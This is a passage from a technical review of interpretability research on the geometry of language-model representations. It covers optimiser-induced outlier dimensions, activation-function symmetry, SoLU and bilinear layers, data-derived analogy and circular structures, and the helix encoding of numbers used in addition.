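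This left Adam as the most likely cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Adam divides each entry by its own size and subtracts a multiple of (1, 1). In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83). Adam again subtracts a multiple of (1, 1), which becomes (1.41, 0) after rotating back. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of (3, 1) with either set of axes. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause only provisionally, because they reached this conclusion by elimination and might have missed another mechanism.

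### Comparing optimisers directly

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested whether the optimiser favours particular axes by changing the optimiser. They trained GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters on web text, using RMSNorm with a single scale. They also changed the softmax in the attention heads so that a head could attend to nothing. An ordinary head must always attend to something, and it often attends to the first token.

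| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, like Adam, scales the update for each weight separately. The two gradient descent models trained eight times longer than the others because they learn slowly, so training length could also explain differences between them and the Adam models. OrthoAdam is a better test because it differs from Adam only in that it rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates the step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. The outliers disappeared with almost no change in perplexity. In a larger model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis from 352 to 3.0, excluding the first token.

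Adam is only one possible cause of outliers. With OrthoAdam and a separate normalisation scale for each coordinate, kurtosis rose to 381, and with LayerNorm it was 188. Outliers also appear under Adam with a single scale, so either Adam or separate scales seems to be enough to cause them. Restoring the ordinary softmax also raised kurtosis again, to 323, though longer runs suggest that this effect is mostly confined to the first token, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 for the other tokens.

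Other training settings affect the size of the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the number it divides by, shrinks them. This fits the explanation based on Adam, because a larger ε makes the division more uniform across weights. But *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that a higher learning rate increased the ratio of the largest to the median value under every optimiser it tested, which dependence on axes alone would not explain.

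Muon should not favour axes in the way Adam does, because rotating the gradient of a weight matrix rotates Muon's update in the same way. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined Muon with a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix for the embeddings. The resulting model had an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 0.04, compared with about 1,819 in standard models. It also lost less accuracy when stored with four bits per number, averaging 35.7 on ten benchmarks compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The test was large, with 1.4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, but it changed three things together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the architecture. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also notes that these effects still have to be separated.

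These results are a reason for caution when interpreting single coordinates of the residual stream. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the text, and suspect that they are a meaningless artefact of the optimiser. Such coordinates can also distort comparisons between activations. The vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although they are orthogonal without the first entry.

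The outliers are good evidence that training can favour axes, but they provide little evidence about why features form lines or planes. The models with independent rotations had no special axes in the stream and predicted text just as well. Their features could still have been directions at arbitrary angles to the axes.

### Whether activation functions make representations cluster

George Bird, a researcher at the University of Manchester, argues that activation functions shape learned representations. An activation function that works on each neuron separately is anisotropic, which means it treats some directions differently from others. Some regions of activation space may therefore be more useful to later layers, and training can move activations toward them. Because the function treats all axes alike, a useful region near one axis has a copy near every other axis, and the network can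 spread its activations over these copies. Bird predicts that activations will cluster in a pattern that follows the function's symmetry, whatever the data.

To look for such clusters, Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, takes two of the directions that the activation function favours and rotates a cone through the plane they span. At each angle θ, the method counts the share of activations inside the cone:

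f(θ) = number of activations with d̂ · b(θ) ≥ ε / total number of activations,

where d̂ is an activation scaled to length one, b(θ) is the centre line of the cone, and ε sets its width. Bird repeats this for every pair of favoured directions. If activations cluster around those directions, the share rises and falls as the cone passes them.

The main example is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, trained on images of handwritten digits. The layer under study had 24 neurons. Bird applied the tanh function along 48 directions, most of which did not coincide with the neurons' axes. After training, the activations clustered around these directions instead of the axes. In some planes, the cone used to measure clustering contained up to about 90% of the dataset, while in many others it contained almost none. No activation function came before this layer,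 so tanh could not have squeezed the activations into clusters directly. Bird also trained the network using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. The experiment is therefore fairly convincing evidence that an activation function can change how training arranges the activations of an earlier layer.

It does not show whether a function without favoured directions would prevent the clusters. For this, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared standard tanh with an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike:

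standard: (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …)
isotropic: tanh(‖x‖) x / ‖x‖

Standard tanh and its isotropic version give the same output for inputs on the axes and different outputs elsewhere. Standard tanh maps (3, 4) to about (0.995, 0.999), which is almost on the diagonal, while the isotropic version maps it to about (0.6, 0.8), which preserves the original direction.

Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, with 18 neurons in the layer under study. With standard tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them. Bird plotted only the activations close to the planes between axes, and their number rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000. With isotropic tanh, the number stayed near 2,000 and the activations formed a fairly smooth cloud. Leaky ReLU has a quite different shape from tanh but showed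 a similar contrast with its own isotropic version, which supports Bird's emphasis on symmetry. Deeper isotropic networks formed some clusters, mostly away from the axes, and Bird attributes these clusters to the task.

These networks are very small, and Bird judged the patterns by eye from plots, without a statistical test. The plots can show faint clusters along the axes even for random data, because many of the planes meet there. This effect is much too weak to explain the beams under standard tanh, but it makes weaker patterns hard to interpret.

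Bird suggests that linear features and superposition may depend on anisotropic functions. The experiments support a narrower claim, because the absence of beams does not show an absence of linear features. A smooth cloud can still store a feature along a direction that a linear probe can read. The residual stream of a transformer is also a different case, because a matrix maps it to the neurons. A layer can align its neurons with any directions in the stream, so clusters around neurons need not appear as clusters around the stream's axes.

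If standard activation functions tend to align features with individual neurons, then those neurons are worth examining, but this is partly a result of engineers' choice of functions. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) develops fully isotropic networks, in which no direction is special and individual neurons have no separate identity. Bird warns that such networks could be harder to audit with existing tools, many of which rely on separate clusters.

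### Designing neurons that are easier to read

Engineers can also choose an activation function in order to bring features into line with neurons. The best-known attempt is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced in 2022. It multiplies each entry of a vector by the corresponding entry of the vector's softmax:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, so large values suppress smaller ones, and (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), barely changes, but one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favours learning each feature on its own neuron.

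Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained ordinary and SoLU models of five sizes, then examined 60 neurons from each without knowing which model a neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if, after a minute or two, a reader could explain at least 80% of its strongest responses with one rule. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. The gain was smaller at 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, from 33% to 42%.

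On its own, SoLU made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed this penalty, but probably also undid some of the intended effect. LayerNorm rescales its input, so a spread-out feature that SoLU has made small can become large again. Some features may therefore have become easier to interpret while others became harder. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model on interpretability, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole improvement. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure, because a neuron whose strongest responses share one meaning may still have several meanings in its weaker responses.

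The experiment still shows that the choice of activation function affects how neurons respond, at least when they activate most strongly. Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than researchers assumed at the time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those an SAE finds, and uses them to trace which parts of a model cause its outputs. This supports examining neurons before training an SAE, although a small set of neurons can account for an output without each neuron having a single meaning.

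### Layers that multiply

A bilinear MLP has no activation function and multiplies two linear readings of its input. Neuron k computes (wₖ · x)(vₖ · x), and with output weights αₖ the whole layer computes

xᵀQx, where Q = α₁w₁v₁ᵀ + α₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, argue that training keeps the parts of a task separate in such a layer. Like Saxe and colleagues, they split what the task requires, here the matrix Q, into components in orthogonal directions, with strengths sᵢ. If the weights start small and Q lines up with these components, the learned strength cᵢ of each one follows

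dcᵢ/dt = −(aᵢ² + bᵢ²)(cᵢ − sᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ measure how strongly the two sets of weights represent component i. No other component appears in this equation, so the network can learn or lose one without disturbing the rest.

The derivation assumes that Q is already aligned with the components, and it does not cover ReLU networks, so the claim that bilinear layers separate tasks better depends on the experiments.

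In the main experiment, the input had three parts, and the target was the sum of two interactions, one between the first and second parts and one between the second and third. Most neurons in the ReLU network responded to all three parts, while the active neurons in the bilinear network each handled one interaction. Nema and colleagues could delete neurons from the bilinear network to remove nearly all of the first interaction while keeping more than 90% of the second. In the ReLU network, deleting neurons weakened both interactions together.

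The architecture does not require this division of labour. Let p be a reading of the first part, q and r readings of the second, and s a reading of the third. Then

pq + rs = ½(p + s)(q + r) + ½(p − s)(q − r).

The two neurons on the left each handle one interaction, while the two on the right each mix all three parts. Both pairs compute the same function, so something in training must have favoured the first arrangement. It could be the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights. Training with a rotated optimiser such as OrthoAdam would help separate these possible causes.

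The tasks also suit bilinear layers, which can compute products exactly, while ReLU layers have to approximate them. In another task, stepping around a cycle of 400 points, the bilinear network's predictions stayed accurate for about 80 repeated steps and the ReLU network's for fewer than 10. Networks with SwiGLU and GeGLU, activation functions that also multiply two readings, came close to the bilinear result. Many current language models use SwiGLU, so their neurons may share some of this tendency. However, Nema and colleagues tested only small, clearly structured problems and do not claim that the result extends to open-ended ones.

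### Directions singled out by what they do

Some recent work uses the word "privileged" for directions that have no connection with coordinate axes. The main example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. For every token in the vocabulary, they look for the direction in an intermediate layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They calculate how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′, and average this over positions and a thousand prompts:

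J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction per token. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. Averaging separates a general disposition to output a word from the use of that word in one context.

Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. In Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5, they often correspond to words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "halfway" while the model is counting to five. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. These directions interact with the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions do, so Gurnee and colleagues call them "mechanistically privileged".

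This is compatible with the rotation argument. If we rotate the stream and its weights, these directions rotate too, and the model uses them exactly as before. A researcher who reads the stream one coordinate at a time would have no particular reason to find them. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, the directions together may span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the set of points that can be made by combining a few of the directions with positive coefficients, which is not an ordinary subspace.

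The evidence is recent and comes mostly from the group that developed the method. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* tested whether the Jacobian lens could recover the model's own next token on 60 prompts. At all 11 layers tested, the lens did worse than the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the unembedding directly. This is only weak evidence against the original result, because the Jacobian lens is also meant to detect words the model may output later, and GPT-2 is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that we should expect some working memory of this kind, because the intermediate results of a calculation have to pass through the residual stream. But its argument that these results would take the form of directions starts from the linear representation hypothesis, so it cannot independently support that hypothesis.

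## The case that the geometry comes from the data

The explanations so far attribute the geometry to the architecture, the optimiser or the activation function, but similar geometry also appears in much simpler learners, including word-vector models with no layers. This suggests that the structure is present in the text, and that very different learners recover it because they all model the same statistics.

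### Word vectors and analogies

Word2vec (2013) learns a single vector for each word from the words that appear near it. It became famous because taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The step from "man" to "king" is therefore nearly parallel to the step from "woman" to "queen".

Such models learn only from how often words occur together. Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

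PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

The pointwise mutual information of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. As *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec is closely related to factorising the table of these values, which means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the table's entries.

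Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* why factorising the table produces parallel steps. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes and assume that each attribute multiplies the chance of two words appearing together by its own factor. The logarithm in PMI turns the product of these factors into a sum. Suppose that matching in gender adds 0.36 to two words' PMI and differing subtracts 0.36, while matching or differing in royalty adds or subtracts 0.64. Apart from a constant shared by all pairs, the table is then as follows.

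| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.00 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| queen | 0.28 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.28 |
| man | −0.28 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| woman | −1.00 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The two-dimensional vectors (0.6, 0.8) for "king", (−0.6, 0.8) for "queen", (0.6, −0.8) for "man" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "woman" reproduce the table's dot products exactly. King minus man and queen minus woman both equal (0, 1.6). In general, d attributes can distinguish 2^d words, but the table needs at most d + 1 dimensions, so the low-dimensional subspace follows from the statistics.

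The pattern also persists when much of the data is missing or noisy. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words, which removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, and added noise to the rest. On Wikipedia text, accuracy hardly fell when they erased the co-occurrences of the pairs being tested, such as "king" with "queen". Every gendered word helps determine the gender direction, so removing a few pairs barely changes it.

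Analogies are less reliable than the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, another word-vector model, reportedly scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but below 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark. This may be because, under the attribute model, two steps are parallel only if the relation changes the same attributes in every pair, with the same effect on the surrounding words. Plurals probably come close to this, but many other relations do not, and a broader benchmark will include more of them. The early successes therefore partly reflected which relations researchers had chosen to test. Words with several meanings, such as "bank", also make analogies less reliable because their statistics combine those meanings.

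### Why months form a circle

Attributes with two values produce directions, but months, years and places vary along a scale. Language models tend to arrange months in a circle, years along a curve and places on a curved sheet. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive all three shapes from one property of text, which they call translation symmetry. For example, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January appears with March about as often as June appears with August.

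When a scale wraps around, as the calendar does, this symmetry makes the co-occurrence table circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place. Here is an invented example with four seasons.

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

To factorise the table, we need its eigenvectors, the patterns that it only rescales:

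1. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so this pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Its entries are the cosines of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.
2. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which lists the sines of the same angles, also has eigenvalue 2.
3. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 4, but it moves all the seasons equally and disappears when we subtract their average. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.
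4. A word's coordinate on each component is its entry in the eigenvector, scaled to length one, times the square root of the eigenvalue. This puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1).

The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. Waves appear in every circulant table because shifting all the words by one place leaves the table unchanged, and a shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine with the same frequency, which together span a plane.

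The data determines which planes matter most. On Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. In the limit of many evenly spaced words, the pair of waves with n cycles per year then has a variance proportional to

2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the interval over which co-occurrence fades, measured in half-years. If σ = 1, the wave with one cycle per year has about 3.7 times the variance of the wave with two. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle, and the smaller components add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. For places, the largest components are slow waves across the map.

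This also explains how linear probes can recover a year or a latitude from a curved arrangement. A probe can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight ramp, as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove that, with r components and a D-dimensional scale, the squared error of the best probe shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D). So a probe that predicts the year accurately does not show that the network stores years along a line.

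### Tests on word vectors and language models

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. Months and years had the predicted symmetry, and their word vectors followed the predicted curves. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, where heavy coverage of particular years breaks the symmetry. However, they computed these vectors directly from the co-occurrence table rather than training them with word2vec. The test therefore confirms that the text has the predicted statistics, but the claim that training finds the same vectors rests on earlier work.

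The language models provide a more independent test. In Gemma 2 2B, activations for the months formed a circle and those for years an open curve, while the largest components for 48 US states varied slowly across the map. A text-embedding model gave similar maps. The comparison is mostly visual, and for the states in Gemma, Karkada and colleagues left out the largest component because it tracked how many tokens a name has. They also found an effect that word counts cannot explain. When they gave the model the word "May" alone, it was out of place on the circle because it is also a verb. When "May" followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers.

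Karkada and colleagues also erased every co-occurrence between two months. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional word vectors. Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". Ten such words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle survives because the eigenvalues for seasonality grow with the number of seasonal words, while the months account for only 12 × 12 entries in the co-occurrence matrix. Removing a few relevant sentences from the training data is therefore unlikely to remove the geometry.

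The same approach shows another way orthogonal subspaces could arise. If season and yes-or-no attributes influence co-occurrence independently, their contributions to PMI add. Karkada and colleagues prove that the word vectors then have one subspace for season and a separate direction for each attribute, all orthogonal to one another. These vectors resemble the factored representations that Shai and colleagues found in transformers, but the proof doesn't involve attention or a residual stream.

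However, the theory assumes a learner whose training fits dot products between vectors to something close to a logarithm of probabilities, much as the softmax readout does. The data determines which subspaces appear and what shape the words form inside them, but a learner that compared words in some other way might not use subspaces at all.

Even the circle depends partly on how the model is trained. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. As with final activations and unembedding vectors, we can stretch one set along some direction and shrink the other to compensate, so a circle and an ellipse fit the text equally well. Karkada and colleagues get a circle by assuming that the two sets start as rotated copies of each other and that gradient descent preserves the balance between them. Their explanation therefore relies on an inductive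 bias of the optimiser and starting weights, though the rest of it depends on the data.

### How often a fact appears

If the data determines the geometry, changes in the data should change how linear it is. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for this in factual relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation they fitted one linear map

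o ≈ Ws + b,

where s is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They estimated W and b from eight examples. To test the map, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would name another object from the same relation, such as "guitar". The share of successful edits is the map's causality score.

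They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish their training data, the score correlated more strongly with this count (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the subject-object pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The point in training at which a relation reached this threshold made little difference. After 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the eventual total, the most frequent relations already had good linear maps.

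These are correlations, because Merullo and colleagues did not change the frequency of any fact. Common relations may also be simpler, for instance if each subject has only one possible object. The higher threshold for OLMo-1B suggests that model size matters too, although three models are too few to establish this.

In OLMo-7B's training data, a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. With a few examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. The model must therefore have some way of retrieving these facts that a single linear map does not capture. A researcher who tested only well-known facts would overestimate how linear the model is.

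Merullo and colleagues also used linearity to estimate frequency. They trained a regression on OLMo-7B and used it to estimate how often objects appeared in GPT-J's training text. Its estimates were within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when it used only the model's probabilities. It was hardly better than a simple average at estimating how often pairs appeared together, although the main finding was that this frequency is linked to linearity.

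### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as different shadows of the same world.

Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument relies on co-occurrence. If a network learns to tell whether two observations came from nearby moments or from unrelated ones, then at its optimum the dot product of their representations equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. If images and sentences were both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, their PMI tables would be identical. An image model and a text model would then have the same dot products, and so the same geometry up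 to rotation. Real images and sentences are not complete records. Huh and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture conveys.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures convergence by taking pairs of images and captions and finding each item's nearest neighbours in two models. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on downstream tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is still well above the score of about 0.01 expected from unrelated models with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs.

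The strongest objection is that some similarity scores rise with the size of a model even when the representations are unrelated, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. One reason is that wider models have more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise. Another is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which image, recalculated the best match, and counted only the similarity above this baseline.

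They repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the dot products in two representations. It stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that models' representations are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry or even on local distances.

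This conclusion is still disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues showed that the way the correction treats the best match over layers can make the global trend disappear. They regard global convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence in general "overwhelming", but finds no consensus about what models are converging on.

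Shared neighbours are also weak evidence about subspaces. If we bend a row of evenly spaced points into a gentle arc, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, so this measure cannot distinguish a line from a curve. Similarity between models also doesn't have to come from data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, but only 0.612 between trained ones, so some of the similarity between transformers exists before training. The word vectors are better evidence that data shapes the geometry, because they share so little architecture with the language models they resemble.

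### What the data does not explain

Even when text contains a statistical pattern, a network trained on it may not store that pattern in a form that a linear probe can read. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same periodic patterns in the number embeddings of every model examined, and even in raw token frequencies, but linear probes on LSTMs stayed at chance unless the networks had residual connections. The data alone cannot explain this difference, because the networks learned from the same text.

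Another gap concerns features without a simple symmetry. The attribute model covers two-valued properties of words, such as gender, but Karkada and colleagues say the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as "mammal" within "animal", remains unexplained. This geometry may need less explanation than it seems to, since Golechha and colleagues found the same geometry for categories of unrelated objects.

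Features of whole passages are harder to explain. Lee and colleagues list studies that found directions for truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, which are not properties of single words. One could extend the theory by giving the table a row for every context and a column for every next word. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* takes roughly this approach and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. But most long contexts occur only once, so each of their rows contains a single observed word. To predict well, a network has to treat some contexts as similar, and the counts alone do not determine which ones.

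## The case that many features are curved or stored by size

Experiments since 2024 suggest that the circle of months in word vectors is more than an unused by-product of text statistics. Language models calculate with circles, helices and more complicated curves, each inside a subspace of a few dimensions. Some small recurrent networks store information in the length of a vector, where linear probes fail to find it.

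### Seven days on a circle

Place the days of the week at equal intervals on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0) and the day k days later at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

A linear threshold can pick out any one day. Along Monday's direction, Monday is at 1, Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday are at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday are at −0.90, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Monday. A researcher who trained a yes-or-no probe for each day would get perfect scores on all seven, and might conclude that the model has seven unrelated day features.

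No single direction captures the cyclic order of the days of the week, because projecting their circle onto a line interleaves the days from its two halves. For example, along a direction tilted slightly from Monday toward Tuesday, the projections from highest to lowest are Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Adding a fixed vector can't move every day to the next one either, because adding it seven times would have to return each day to its starting point, which only the zero vector does. A rotation by 51.4 degrees does move every day forward, and a weight matrix can perform it because rotation is linear.

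Straight paths between days also leave the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday has length cos(3π/7), or about 0.22. It points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday but lies far inside the circle, where there are no days. Steering an activation partway from Monday to Thursday could therefore produce one that ordinary text never produces.

### Features that do not split into directions

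Some planes are just two one-dimensional features side by side. To separate these from genuinely two-dimensional features, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
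- The feature is a mixture of two features that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, would be an example.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. The circle of days is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other and a straight line passes through at most two of its seven points. For example, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0.

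Noisy activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores instead. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that one part of the feature gives about the other, over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a thin straight band. An irreducible feature should score high on separability and low on mixture.

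To find candidates, they grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders. If the days of the week lie on a circle, two directions are enough to reconstruct its plane, but nearly every day would activate both. The autoencoders' sparsity penalty therefore favours many directions spread around the circle, with few active at once. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so grouping similar directions recovers the plane. This method found circular arrangements of days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and of days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger language model.

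Engels and colleagues picked out the GPT-2 examples by eye before scoring them. Among 1,000 groups, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th on a combination of the two scores, though months fell to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The researchers say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable features of this kind. Their method may miss some, or there may not be many. The search shows that irreducible features exist, but not that they are common.

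### Calculating with days and months

A circle could appear in the activations without affecting the output, so Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite having the circles, which fits the view that the circles come from the statistics of text, whether or not a model learns to calculate with them.

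The researchers then changed the day inside the model:

1. They reduced the activations on the day's token to their five largest principal components.
2. In that space they fitted a linear map from each activation to its day's position on an ideal circle.
3. They moved the activation to the position of another day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually changed the answer more than swapping all five components did. The result is also less vulnerable to the patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, because the fit used only the names of the days and did not search for directions that changed the output.

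When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to arbitrary points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. They also compared a plane obtained from the SAE groups for layer 8 with the plane they had fitted to the layer's activations. They measured the effect as the average score of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. The fitted plane did slightly better in layer 8 (−2.58 against −2.01), but in layer 6 it had no useful effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still worked (−2.32).

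These interventions alone do not rule out seven separate features arranged in a ring. Better evidence of a continuous circle comes from phrases such as "very late on Monday", which Mistral represented between Monday and Tuesday, and "very early on Monday", which shifted toward Sunday.

### Numbers on a helix

Whole numbers need both an order that never repeats and digits that do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They describe the activation for a number a as a matrix C times the list

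a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first entry gives a number's position along a line, and each period T adds a circle. With one circle, the shape would be a helix, like a spring. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, but different positions on the line and on the circle with period 100.

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. The sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. Because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, adding angles requires multiplication, which a linear map cannot do when both numbers vary. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last token, and MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix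 for the sum. Later MLP layers turn that helix into an answer.

To test whether the model uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a prompt with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix for the correct number. The table gives the rise in the correct answer's score at the best layer. The comparison uses nine principal components, as many as the helix has entries.

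| Task | Full activation | Principal components | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

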